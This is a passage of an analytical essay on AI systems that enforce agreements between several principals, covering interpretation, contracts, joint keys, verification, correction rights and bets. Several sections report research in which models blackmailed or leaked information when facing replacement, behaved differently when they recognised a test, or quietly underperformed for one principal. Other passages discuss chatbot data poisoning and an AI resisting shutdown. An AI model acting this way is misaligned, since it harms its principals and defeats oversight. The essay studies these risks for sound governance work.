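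These rules leave room for dispute. Suppose Alice gets the cake if it "looks red" to the robot, and the cake is green but lit by a red lamp. Alice wins by the ordinary meaning of the words, but Bob wins if the parties meant to bet on the cake's actual color. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law-following AI should follow the text of a law or its purpose. The workshop did not settle this, and the parties to a control agreement would have to choose before signing.

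States may also want their agents to favor them. A government's lawyers often look for a defensible reading that suits the government, even if a neutral judge would prefer another. If each state's agents do the same, the two sides will apply the same treaty differently. A shared AI avoids this because it is the only interpreter, but the parties then have more reason to fight over who trains it.

They may also try to influence its sources. Because a state's later practice can affect what a treaty means, a party could gain by planting false records of that practice. *Treaty-Following AI* cites studies of a network of websites that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence chatbots. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. Restricting the AI to an archive that all the parties have authenticated would make this kind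 of influence harder.

The parties can also write their own rules of interpretation and appoint a tribunal. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases in advance, so that the AI had precedents before the first real dispute, and human judges would still make the final decisions. The risk is that the tribunal's rulings gradually depart from what the states meant, and that the states withdraw.

An AI may also apply the terms more strictly than the parties expected. O'Keefe and colleagues note that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and that automatic monitoring can enforce rules more aggressively than legislators intended. Suppose a control agreement requires principals to report faults within a day and lowers the priority of anyone who is late. Human partners would probably overlook a report that was an hour late. If the parties are relying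 on such tolerance, they should write it into the agreement.

An AI's legal ability may soon be less of a problem than knowing whether its stated reasons are the ones that determined its answer. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's best grade on law school exams in 2022 was a B, while OpenAI's later model o3 received several A+ grades. *Treaty-Following AI* describes experiments by Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis in which models correctly explained how to establish a rule of customary international law but, when asked how they had reached their own answers, turned out to have used a different method. The parties could ignore the reasons and test the AI on many cases until they were satisfied with its verdicts, but this works only if the AI behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

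### Terms run by a program and terms read by a judge

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, July 2026) compared two ways of enforcing an agreement between AI agents. In the experiment, language models played a game on a four-by-four board, where two players start in one corner and try to reach the opposite one. A player gives up a red chip to enter a red square and a blue chip to enter a blue square. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green chips for the start and goal squares. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over.

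A player may promise to pay for the other's later moves but can break that promise. Without a contract, players failed to make 32% of the promised payments on average, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models.

In other games, the players could first negotiate a contract about which squares each would pay for. In one version, another language model turned the deal into a structured list, both players approved it, and a program transferred the chips. A player who could not pay scored zero. In a second version, the contract stayed in ordinary language. Before each move, a language model acting as judge read the whole negotiation and decided whether the contract covered that move.

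On the boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 79% of games with the program, 61% with no contract, and 46% with the judge and an agreement in ordinary language.

Wyse and colleagues found the judge highly accurate, so misjudged cases don't seem to be the explanation. The contracts also covered about the same number of squares in both versions, roughly 2.6 per game. The two players together needed help with four, so they usually had to make further deals during the game. They proposed 3.0 such deals per game and accepted 1.4 with the program, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted with the judge. When players turned down a deal, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time with the judge and 74% with the program. They seem to have believed the looser contract gave them more than it did.

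Principals could make the same mistake if they sign a general promise to "share the benefits fairly" and stop negotiating. Itemised terms make it easier to see what is missing. They work best when the parties can list the relevant situations in advance, as they can on a board with 16 squares. In a control agreement, a program could apply the odds formula and deliver fixed shares, while a judge handled surprises such as red lamps.

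On boards where only one player needed help, program-enforced contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. A powerful state would want a clearer benefit to itself before signing. The experiment was also limited in that each of the six models played only against a copy of itself, usually once per board, and none was among the strongest models of mid-2026. The players could not renegotiate, and no human had anything at stake.

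### Models that depart from their instructions

The program in that game always made the required transfers. An AI that runs laboratories or allocates computing power has much more freedom, and evidence from 2026 suggests that such systems don't always do what people ask.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, in an internal trial, a model the company had trained for long tasks took unwanted actions that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, started monitoring whole sequences of actions and then restored limited use. A control agreement may last for years, so a short trial of the AI before signing could miss failures of this kind.

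*Treaty-Following AI* cites tests in which leading models, working as agents, resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information, often against direct orders. They did so when they faced replacement by a newer version, or when the company's aims moved away from the goal it had first given them. Principals who share an AI may later want to replace it or change its terms, so they would need to test how it reacts to both. Such tests are not conclusive, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

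A shared AI might also work less well for one principal without openly disobeying anyone. Suppose it completed 60% of Alice's tasks but only 50% of equally hard ones for Bob, without any change to its weights. An open refusal would alert Bob to a problem, but to detect this gap he would have to compare matched work for himself and for Alice. If the tasks were independent, he would need about 200 from each principal before he could expect the difference to reach two standard errors. With only a few large projects, he might never find out.

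None of this evidence comes from an AI enforcing an agreement, and it does not refute the claim that faithful enforcement is possible with enough time and money. But principals who sign an agreement now will have to rely on models of roughly this kind. They can reduce the risk by giving the AI less discretion over who gets what, and by paying independent auditors to compare the work it does for each of them.

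### Other ways to make a promise credible

The parties need not rely only on the AI's goodwill. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys ways separate AI systems might make credible promises to each other, and most of these methods could also help make a shared AI's promises credible.

| Mechanism | How it backs a promise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Each side inspects how the other's AI makes decisions | Modern systems are hard to interpret |
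| Central arbitrator | A much more capable system judges whether a promise is sincere | The cost may exceed the gains from the deals |
| Network of trust | Someone whom both sides trust vouches for each to the other | It needs some trust to exist already |
| Automatic device | A simple trigger acts without anyone's decision | It cannot adapt to surprises or accept correction |
| Delegation | A representative with different incentives does the bargaining | The appointment itself has to be credible |
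| Repetition and punishment | Those who break promises lose later deals | It fails if one late decision outweighs the rest |

Two AI systems with fully transparent designs could merge their utility functions into one, much as Critch's principals do when they agree on a weighted sum. Leskelä doubts that systems built by current methods will be transparent enough, but suggests that advanced AI systems might later redesign themselves to be easier to inspect.

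The automatic device most resembles the program in the board game. Leskelä's example is the Soviet nuclear control system, presumably built so that sensors alone could trigger retaliation. Such systems have come close to launching by mistake because of unusual weather. Automatic devices can carry out simple threats, but Leskelä doubts that one simple enough for outsiders to check could represent a complicated contract.

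Leskelä also expects AI systems to find it easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion. Checking a commitment usually takes effort from both sides, and the target of a threat has little reason to help prove that the threat is real. Alice and Bob would both help verify a robot that divides cake, at least before they know the colour.

### What the loser can still do

An AI can enforce terms only over what it controls. Once Bob has lost priority, he may still be able to

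- withhold the chips, electricity, data or maintenance that the AI needs;
- persuade the company that hosts the AI, or a government, to replace it;
- use what he has learned to build a rival;
- take the hardware or the goods by force.

The legal argument in *Treaty-Following AI* assumes that states keep the power to shut down their own AI agents. A state is responsible for what its agents do partly because it supplies their computing power and can stop them at any moment. So an agent can refuse to help its state breach a treaty, but it can't prevent the state from switching it off and using another system that will help.

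That refusal is still valuable even if the robot can be beaten, because it makes leaving slower and less likely to succeed. In the earlier calculation, Bob's exit payoff was 30p − 10, where p is his chance of success. If he could order the robot to hand over half the cake, p would be close to 1 and his exit payoff close to 20, which rules out a bet. If the robot refuses and he has to overpower it, p might fall to one third. His exit payoff is then zero, and Alice and Bob can get the full gain from their bet without guaranteeing the loser anything.

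Refusing to help does much less against a principal who withholds something the AI needs. Bob, for example, may not have to overpower anyone to cut off its electricity. The parties can prepare by storing supplies or using several suppliers. The shared AI also has little control over whether Bob builds a rival AI. Treaty-following agents could refuse to help him, but he might use people or other systems instead. *Treaty-Following AI* says large data centres are difficult to keep secret, because they use so much energy and governments can spy on them.

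### Joint keys

The simplest way for Bob to get around the robot's refusal is to reprogram it. The parties can prevent this by setting up the AI to accept a change only if at least k of the n principals approve it with digital keys.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide one key among several people. Suppose any two of three principals should be able to act, and the key is the number 7. The parties choose a straight line that meets the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and give each principal one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two principals can draw the line and find the 7. A principal with only one point can draw a line through it to any value on the axis, and so learns nothing about the key. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which this is exactly true.) To require three principals, the parties use a parabola, and so on for larger numbers.

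With Shamir's method, whoever puts the key together can use it again without the others. In newer signature schemes, the complete key never exists in one place. Each principal uses their share to approve one particular change, and the AI checks that k of them have approved it.

Under such a rule, any n − k + 1 principals can block a change, and if more than n − k lose their keys, nobody can change the system again. Alice and Bob would both have to approve every change, so Bob could not rewrite the terms after "red". With more principals, the choice of k determines how easily some of them can rewrite the terms for the rest.

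### Checking that the right system is running

Keys are useless if the host can secretly run a different program. The parties can record a fingerprint of the approved AI, a short number that a standard formula computes from the whole file. Changing even one of the model's parameters will almost certainly change the fingerprint. The parties must also confirm that the machine is running the file they checked. Some chips can produce a signed statement of what they have loaded, though the parties must then trust the chips.

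*Treaty-Following AI* proposes further checks. Inspectors could monitor data centres' electricity use, which might reveal computation that the agents' written reasoning does not account for. Agents could also be required to connect to a certified server that compares a random sample of their legal judgments with those of an independent AI. The paper treats reliable verification as unsolved.

The approved AI can still reach the wrong result if someone feeds it false observations. Suppose Alice correctly expects 60% of deliveries to arrive on time, Bob expects 50%, and Bob's staff keep the delivery records. If they record one in ten on-time deliveries as late, the AI will receive data showing a 54% on-time rate. Alice will then slowly lose priority to Bob, and no check on the software will reveal the problem. The parties should therefore protect the sensors and records as carefully as the AI,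 perhaps by having each side keep its own.

Upgrades cause similar difficulties. A principal who gains from the present system can refuse to approve its successor, and one who is losing can try to secretly add new behaviour to the successor. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses whether agents doing AI research could ensure that their successors also follow the treaty. It warns that this might require giving the agents so much access and authority that a misaligned one could do serious harm.

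### When the terms contain a mistake

AI safety researchers generally want AI systems to be correctable, meaning that people can stop them or change their goals after finding a fault. An AI that holds Bob to an agreement has to refuse his corrections, so it will also enforce any errors in the agreement.

Suppose a clerk reverses Bob's odds, so that the record shows both him and Alice as 90% sure the cake is red. The robot then has no disagreement to bet on and will split the cake whatever its colour. If Alice and Bob notice the error before the robot looks at the cake, they will both want to correct it, since each expects 27 from the intended bet and only 20 from the split.

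If they notice the error only after the robot has reported "green", Bob asks for a correction, because the intended terms would give him the whole cake and the faulty ones give him half. Alice withholds her key because the correction would take her from 20 to nothing, so the robot splits the cake.

A common reply to the conflict is that the principals can still correct the AI together, even though none of them can correct it alone. This is compatible with Finnveden and colleagues' view that it may be good for an institution to resist every change except those from a few accepted sources, such as a democratic vote. Joint correction works well for faults that harm everybody, and for faults that the principals find before they know whom a correction would favour. But once a fault benefits one principal, that principal can refuse the correction, as in any other renegotiation.

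Letting the loser correct the AI without anyone else's consent would destroy the agreement, because losers have a strong incentive to claim that something went wrong. Suppose 5 of every 100 losses result from a genuine error, and losers complain about all 5 but also about 76 of the other 95. Only 5 of the 81 complaints, about 6%, are then justified. If losers forfeited a deposit for an unfounded complaint, they might make only 10 of those instead of 76. That would leave 15 complaints, a third of them justified, which an outside arbitrator could investigate.

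The arbitrator's powers should be narrow. The arbitrator could find the clerk's mistake by comparing the robot's record with the signed agreement, without deciding who deserves the cake. An arbitrator with a wider power to correct "unfair results" might even things out after the draw, as most of the subjects in the Kenyan lottery experiment did.

Stopping the AI raises a different problem from changing it. OpenAI could pause its long-running model as soon as it found the failures because it didn't need anyone else's consent. If a pause had required every principal's key, a principal who benefited from the failures could have kept the model running. This is a reason to let each principal stop the AI alone, but Bob could then threaten to switch the robot off unless Alice gave him half the cake.

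Limiting Bob to a short pause reduces his leverage. Suppose he can stop the robot once, for a day, after which it restarts on the original terms unless he and Alice both agree to change them. If the delay makes the cake slightly stale and lowers its value to Alice from 30 to 29, she would give up at most a twentieth of the cake to avoid it. A day may be too short to find a serious fault, but a longer pause would give Bob more leverage. An independent inspector could have the power to extend the pause.

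These arrangements work only if the AI lets people use them. An AI strong enough to fight off Bob might also be able to fight off Alice and Bob together, in which case they could correct it only if it didn't resist. A more cautious design would have the AI refuse orders from a single principal but never resist a shutdown. People would then have to defend the hardware, and a principal who controlled the building could still end the agreement.

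## Deciding whether to bind the principals at all

Even if Alice and Bob could build a robot that neither could stop alone, they would still have to decide whether to use it. It would bind them to a bet that one of them made by mistake just as it would bind them to a sensible insurance deal.

### What binding makes possible

When they sign, Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet and only 20 from an even split. If the bet harms nobody else, an outsider seems to have little reason to object. Each can expect 27 only if the agreement binds them both, because the loser would otherwise reopen it.

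Critch wants terms to be attractive so that parties don't walk away, because he worries that those who do may end up fighting, either in wars over AI or over whose technical standards prevail. In the interview with Filan, he pointed out that a mediator may not know how well each party could do alone. Suppose each party's fallback is equally likely to be worth anything from 10 to 30, independently of the other's. An even split satisfies both parties 25% of the time, while the bet satisfies both 72% of the time.

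Some deals are also possible only before anyone knows the outcome, just as nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this to the period before an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly speeding up its own development).

Its main example is a deal between the United States and China. Without a deal, one gains a decisive lead and ends up with 10,000 units of resources, while the other is left with 1. Each values resources by their logarithm, so every tenfold increase is worth the same. If each is equally likely to win, having no deal is worth as much to each side as 100 units for certain, whereas an equal division would give each 5,000. The table shows how the surplus, meaning what remains after each side gets the least it would accept, depends on the odds.

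| Chance that the stronger side wins | Least the stronger side would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | about 4,000 | 2.5 | about 6,000 |
| 95% | about 6,300 | 1.6 | about 3,700 |
| 99% | about 9,100 | 1.1 | about 880 |

If the odds are even now and a year of news will move them to 90:10 one way or the other, waiting a year reduces the surplus by about 3,800 units. Forethought shows that waiting shrinks the surplus on average whatever the current odds, provided both sides share one estimate and update it rationally. The weaker side has more reason to hurry, and if the stronger side prefers to hold out, the weaker side can offer it a larger share for signing now.

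These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If each side valued resources in direct proportion to their amount, neither would gain by trading the gamble for a guaranteed half. The sides also have to agree about the odds. If both were overconfident, each 95% sure of winning, each would prefer the gamble to any share below 6,300 units, and no division of 10,000 could satisfy both.

Forethought discusses two other kinds of deal. One concerns the total amount of resources. Suppose two people will either both have 100 units or both have 10, with equal probability. The first doesn't mind risk, and the second values resources by their logarithm. If the second gives the first 30 units in the good case and receives 8 in the bad one, the first expects 66 units instead of 55. The second also benefits, because their prospects were worth as much to them as a certain 31.6 units and are now worth as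 much as a certain 35.5.

The other concerns what matters morally. Suppose one person thinks a moral theory has a 10% chance of being correct, and that resources can do a hundred times as much good if it is. Another person values resources equally either way. If each has 50 units, the second can promise all 50 if the theory proves correct, in return for 6 units if it doesn't. The first person's expected impact rises from 545 to about 1,040, and the second's expected resources rise from 50 to 50.4. The two could ask an AI system they both trust to judge the theory on an agreed date. Principals who share an AI could use the same kind of deal to move weight between them.

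None of these deals requires the parties to disagree about the odds. Forethought argues generally that every party gains by its own judgment. That argument would also justify the bet over the cake, but Forethought's examples support only insurance and trades between people who value resources differently. Forethought also gives reasons for outsiders to welcome a deal between great powers. A future that two powers share is less likely to end under one autocrat, and it allows for different moral views and trade between them.

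### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Critch's theorem shows that Pareto optimal terms include bets, but he does not recommend such terms. He told Filan, "I don't think that's how you should do things". His main fear is that someone will simply run the formula. People would sign up because the terms looked excellent according to their own beliefs, and those with mistaken beliefs would lose their say.

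Critch used the interview itself as an example. Suppose a guest agrees to record a podcast on condition that the recording stays private, but the host knows that the software company does not respect privacy. The guest takes part only because of a false belief, and has in effect lost a bet to the host. Critch concluded that getting people to cooperate trades off against treating them fairly, and said he did not know the right balance. He would like principals to share information so that they start on equal terms.

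In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Philippe Mongin (2015) had already questioned whether agreement of this kind should count for anything. He imagines a poor, traditional country beside a rich, fast-growing one. Everyone in the poor country wants a bridge across the border. Some want it because they expect goods and people from the rich country to end the old way of life. The rest expect a little more convenience and no threat to that way of life. An international organisation is willing to pay for the bridge, but Mongin argues that it should not treat the unanimous wish as a reason to build it.

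Mongin argues that an outsider who ranks two options needs a reason for the ranking. A preference is not in itself a reason, so the outsider has to look at why people hold it. When their reasons contradict each other, as Alice's and Bob's do, they give the outsider no basis for a ranking. Mongin calls such agreement spurious unanimity. The bridge or the bet may still be good, but consent doesn't show that it is.

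Similar cases arise in politics. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of a constitutional amendment both endorse requiring a two-thirds vote to pass it, because each camp believes that more than two thirds of voters agree with it. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, mentions two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* shows that the problem can arise even between two politicians who consider the same range of probabilities plausible, since each may rely on a different part of the range.

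People can even agree on a probability and all be wrong because of what they haven't told each other. In Mongin's example, an urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who has drawn a white ball assumes the other probably drew a black one, and says "odd". If both say "odd", the observer can work out that both drew white, so the number is even. The two people would also realize this as soon as they compared answers. A mediator should therefore ask principals to explain their forecasts to each other before signing, even when the forecasts match.

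### A test for bets

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014), Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler turn Mongin's objection into a test. They start from the difference between tastes and beliefs. If one person prefers apples and another prefers bananas, they can swap and neither is mistaken. If one person thinks the oil price will probably pass $100 and the other thinks it probably won't, they can make a bet that both welcome, but at most one of them has the right odds.

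A change passes their test if it meets two conditions:

1. Everyone it affects prefers it, given their own beliefs.
2. There is some single probability estimate under which all of them would still prefer it.

The second condition uses an estimate that no party has to hold. In one of the paper's examples, a founder who gives her company a 90% chance of success seeks $1 million from a fund that gives it only 30%. If the company succeeded, it would make a $10 million profit, and the fund would receive half. The fund gains on average whenever the chance of success is above one sixth, and the founder, who puts in none of her own money, gains at any chance above zero. The deal passes because it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

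The bet over the cake fails. Let p be the probability of red. Alice prefers the bet to an even split if 30p > 20, which requires p above two thirds. Bob prefers it if 30(1 − p) > 20, which requires p below one third. No value of p satisfies both. The insurance deal passes. Let p now be the probability that Alice wins the coin toss. She prefers splitting the cake when p is below two thirds, and Bob prefers it when p is above one third, so any value between one third and two thirds satisfies both.

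The bet also gives Alice and Bob a smaller total, 30 whatever the colour, while an even split gives them 40. Gilboa and colleagues generalised this comparison by proving that the second condition holds if and only if, for every weighting of the parties, the change raises the weighted sum of their utilities in at least one possible outcome. With equal weights, the bet lowers the sum after both red and green, so it fails the condition. Because the theorem covers all possible weights, the test works even if nobody can say how Alice's utilities compare with Bob's. It also doesn't require anyone to know the principals' actual beliefs, which is useful because both principals gain by misreporting them.

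Whether an agreement passes the test depends on the alternative. Suppose Alice and Bob would otherwise race for the whole cake. Racing would reduce each person's payoff by 2, and each is 80% sure of winning. Each expects 0.8 × 30 − 2 = 22 from the race, so they refuse an even split but accept the bet. The bet passes when compared with the race, because anyone who thought the race and the colour were both even gambles would expect 15 for each person from the bet and only 13 from the race.

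The best argument for binding principals to a bet is that it replaces a more wasteful gamble they would otherwise take. But comparing a larger agreement only with that gamble can obscure the bets it contains. A joint AI project may be clearly better than a race because it avoids the waste of racing, even if some of its terms are pure bets. A drafter should therefore also compare the agreement with the best version in which the weights stay fixed, and ask whether the principals would sign that version.

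Drafters could cheat on the test by adding an outcome that nobody expects. Suppose the bet also promises Alice and Bob 100 each if the cake turns out to be blue, where an even split would give them 20 each. Both have ruled out blue, but the bet would now pass the test, because an estimate that gave each of the three colours a one-third chance would make it worth about 43 to each of them. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that users of the test need to choose the possible outcomes carefully.

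In 2014 the economists Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed a criterion that closes this loophole. As Gilboa and colleagues explain it, an arrangement is inefficient if, for every probability estimate between the parties' own, some alternative would be better for all of them. The bet over the cake is inefficient by this test if the robot can cut the cake anywhere. If the chance of red is 50%, the bet is worth 15 to each person and an even split is worth 20. If it is 90%, the bet is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob, but giving her nine tenths of the cake whatever the colour would be worth 28 to her and 4 to him.

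Economists usually oppose restrictions on voluntary trade. In *A case for incomplete markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2018) find the usual argument less compelling when people trade because their beliefs differ, and they explore what society might gain from limits. An earlier version (2015) considers limits on borrowing and costs on transactions. They score an arrangement by how the worst-off person fares under the least favourable plausible belief. If any chance of red from 10% to 90% is plausible, the bet scores only 3, since that is all Bob can expect at 90%, and the even split scores 20.

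### Freedom to bet and credit for being right

One reply is that adults may bet if they want to. Mongin leaves room for this by distinguishing the claim that unanimous preferences show what is good from the claim that people are entitled to decide for themselves. He thought spurious agreement was probably a problem for the second claim too, but not a serious enough one to overturn it. So Alice and Bob may be entitled to sign their bet even if a mediator has no reason to recommend it.

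Gilboa and colleagues can imagine someone arguing that we should respect people's beliefs as we respect their tastes, though they disagree. They cannot imagine anyone using that argument to defend a pension fund that gambles its members' money on an unusual forecast. Most parties to a control agreement would be more like the fund than like a person betting their own money. A government that stakes its country's say over a powerful AI on an official forecast is betting something that belongs to its citizens, many of whom would reject the forecast.

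Gilboa and colleagues suggest that regulators could require the parties to a very large financial deal to present a single set of probabilities under which nobody loses. Legislatures could ask for the same before ratifying a control agreement. Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may be too strict for parties who don't think in precise probabilities.

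Another reply is that bets reward people for being right. Forethought sees a benefit in early deals giving more influence to those who bet their wealth on their beliefs or values and were vindicated. Filan made a similar point about the stock market, which seems stable even though better-informed traders gain at others' expense. Critch answered that people had revolted against it, as in Occupy Wall Street, and that the market gives a lot of resources to people and institutions that can afford the best predictions.

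Filan replied that someone who knows little about companies can buy an index fund, which holds a share of the whole market. Under Critch's rule, the equivalent is to adopt the AI's blended forecast. The rule multiplies each principal's weight by the ratio of its own forecast to the blended one, so a principal that always adopts the blended forecast keeps its starting weight. A cautious state could join on those terms and never lose priority, though it would need to know the others' forecasts.

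The appeal to accuracy has a more basic weakness. If the cake is red, Alice has shown that she predicts colours well, which is a reason to listen to her next prediction but not to give her the cake. An AI could rely more on her forecasts while giving her aims the same weight as before. Alice and Bob would then have to give up the 27 each expected, and would have less incentive to improve their forecasts, but neither could lose their say by being wrong about a fact.

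### Limiting what the parties can sign away

There are options between binding the principals completely and leaving them free. Forethought, which favours allowing some early deals, worries that people will make enormous commitments before they understand them. Its concern is for people who later realise that their decision was foolish given what they could have known, not for those who regret a fair bet only because they lost. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the country's wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

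Forethought's first safeguard is to allow a deal only if the parties can show that they understand it. For a control agreement, this could mean asking each principal to describe in detail what the AI would do for them if their forecasts were wrong. This would quickly expose a negotiator who had never considered the question. Deciding how much understanding is enough is harder, and Forethought points out that people still disagree about this for organ donation and euthanasia.

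A cap on stakes is easier to enforce. Forethought suggests that nobody should be able to commit more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. If Alice and Bob are each entitled to half the cake, each could stake 5% of the whole cake. The winner would get 55%, worth 21, and the loser 45%, worth 18.

| | Expected by each at signing | Loser's result | Total for both |
|---|---|---|---|
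| Even split | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Bet with a 10% cap | 20.7 | 18 | 39 |
| Full bet | 27 | 0 | 30 |

The cap removes nine tenths of the gain each person expects and nine tenths of the loss. That seems a good trade if the parties' forecasts are unreliable. It may also make the agreement easier to keep, because a loser who still has 18 has little reason to fight for 20. But a capped bet may no longer be attractive enough to stop a race. The two overconfident racers, who each expect 22 from racing, would turn it down.

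Forethought would also let someone void deals that were clearly misconceived from the start. This goes further than courts, which release people from contracts signed under duress or by mistake, but not for poor judgement alone. The parties could agree to have a future AI model review the deal and cancel it if it was badly conceived. Bob will certainly ask for such a review after "red". One red cake hardly shows whether his 10% estimate was careless or merely unlucky, so the reviewer would need a record of the evidence he had when he signed.

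Forethought doesn't think these safeguards are completely reliable, and expects them to block some good deals too. It would start by permitting a few of the most promising deals. It most favours a deal to divide resources between great powers, which it also considers the hardest to achieve.

### Rivals who bind themselves first

An AI that can hold its principals to a joint agreement can also hold one party to a demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, describes two AIs bargaining over a resource. Each can lock its successor into demanding 60% of it, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done so, which commits them to a conflict.

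Suppose two parties are dividing a resource worth 100. If both stay flexible, they split it equally. If only one commits to demanding 60, the other accepts 40. If both commit, their demands are incompatible and the resource is destroyed. Let c be the probability that the other side has already committed. A party that commits expects 60(1 − c), and one that stays flexible expects 40c + 50(1 − c), so committing is better if c is below 20%. If each party believes c is below 20%, both will commit and both will end up with nothing.

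If a party demands 60% unless the other side has made an incompatible demand, a rival who knows about that exception can exploit it by making a high demand first. Each party therefore has a reason to leave the exception out. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) show that the problem can persist even if the two sides can read each other's programs. In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Each principal values its favourite time at 3 and the other's favourite at 1. A third time is worth 1 to each, and no meeting is worth 0. If each principal expects the other's assistant to give way, both assistants may insist on their own principal's favourite time, and the meeting never happens.

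For states considering sharing an AI, the dangerous period is before they sign an agreement. A government that builds commitment technology to make the agreement credible could first use it to bind itself to its own opening demand. States could reduce this risk by developing the technology together and agreeing not to use it on their own demands while they negotiate.

### Improvements that don't depend on anyone's beliefs

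A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off however they would have bargained without it. They don't have to agree about who would have won or what would be fair. In the meeting example, each assistant could keep its original demand but add a rule to take the third time if the demands clash and the other assistant has the same rule. Both principals then get 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about their beliefs, players will always be willing to add a rule that guarantees each of them the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome, which is 1 here. The rule cannot guarantee more, because either player may prefer to hold out for 3.

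*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a more general method. In its example, a version of Chicken, two sides each choose whether to dare or swerve, and the result is terrible for both if both dare. Before choosing, the sides sign an agreement that changes the outcomes of their choices.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
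|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Because this rule applies to every payoff, each side ranks its options as before, and a side that would have dared has just as much reason to dare now. Neither side is worse off, whatever the two would have done.

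The extra value comes from an option the second side would never choose alone, which is to concede completely, giving the first side 8 and itself 0. If the first dares and the second swerves, the agreement makes the second concede and the first transfer 3 back, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both dare, the agreement holds a lottery in which they clash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2 each. Some chance of a real clash has to remain, because without it daring would be more attractive than before.

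This method can help principals who cannot agree on starting weights and might otherwise build separate systems. It could also reduce the damage if Bob fought over the cake after losing the bet, but it can't help him recover his loss, because he can gain only at Alice's expense.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several versions of the method on random two-player games with three to nine options per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Safe improvements were much more common, and larger, when the players could pay each other. But payments also tended to make it harder to choose among the available improvements, because there was more to divide. The method assumes that people treat two games with the same structure in the same way. The simulations take this for granted, but it might not hold for governments facing a real crisis.

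Making conflict less harmful can also encourage it. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that parties may raise their original demands if they expect an agreement to soften the consequences. Bob has a one-third chance of winning half the cake by force and loses 10 if he fails, so his exit payoff is zero. If a truce clause removed that loss, his exit payoff would rise to 6.7, and he would fight.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a way to keep the penalty for clashing but avoid the waste. In a version of Chicken, two principals lose 9 each if both dare. They agree that if both choose to dare, they will swerve instead, which gives them 3 each, and then pay 12 each to an outsider. Both still end up at −9, so daring is as risky as before. They sell the outsider the right to this payment in advance. If each side dares one time in six, the outsider can expect to collect 24 once in 36 times, so the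 right is worth about 0.67, which the two sides can share whatever happens. Because the outsider profits when both sides dare, it must have no influence over either of them.

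## Choosing who may change the agreement later

Principals who bind themselves to an agreement still need a way to change it, because they will have made mistakes and left things out. The amendment rule sets whose consent a change requires. It also determines whether the bets in the agreement are binding, because principals who lose a bet will vote to undo it if the rule lets them.

### Five principals and one winner

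Suppose Alice, Bob, Carol, Dan and Erin run companies that share an AI, which divides 100 units of computing time among them each year. Each starts with a weight of 0.2. They will soon learn which of five technologies works best. Each favors a different one, giving it a 60% chance and the other four 10% each. Alice turns out to be right. By the odds formula, her weight is now proportional to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and everyone else's to 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. That gives her 0.6 of the total and the other four 0.1 each.

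If each principal's utility is the logarithm of their computing time, the AI maximises the weighted sum of utilities by dividing the time in proportion to the weights. Alice gets 60 units and the others get 10 each. At signing, each principal believed they had a 60% chance of getting 60 units and a 40% chance of getting 10, which they valued as much as a guaranteed 29 units. An even split would have given them 20 each.

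| Consent needed for a change | What the four losers can do together | What Alice can do |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the five principals | Reset the weights | Change the terms with two allies |
| Four of the five principals | Reset the weights | Block a reset with one ally |
| All five principals | Block a change | Block a change |
| More than half of current weight | Nothing | Change the terms alone |
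| Two thirds of current weight | Block a change | Change the terms with one ally |
| Two thirds of current weight and three principals | Block a change | Change the terms with two allies |

If three votes are enough to change the agreement, the losers will reset the weights, since each then gets 20 units instead of 10. Everyone therefore expects 20 at signing, and the bet is worth nothing. The losers may go further than a reset, because any three principals could divide all the time among themselves and get 33 units each. Requiring four votes doesn't help Alice, because there are four losers. When each principal has one vote and a bet has only one winner, that winner can block a change only if the agreement requires a unanimous vote.

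Requiring unanimity preserves the bet and still allows changes that everyone wants. But it also lets Alice veto a correction, even if someone misread the tests and Bob's technology was really the best.

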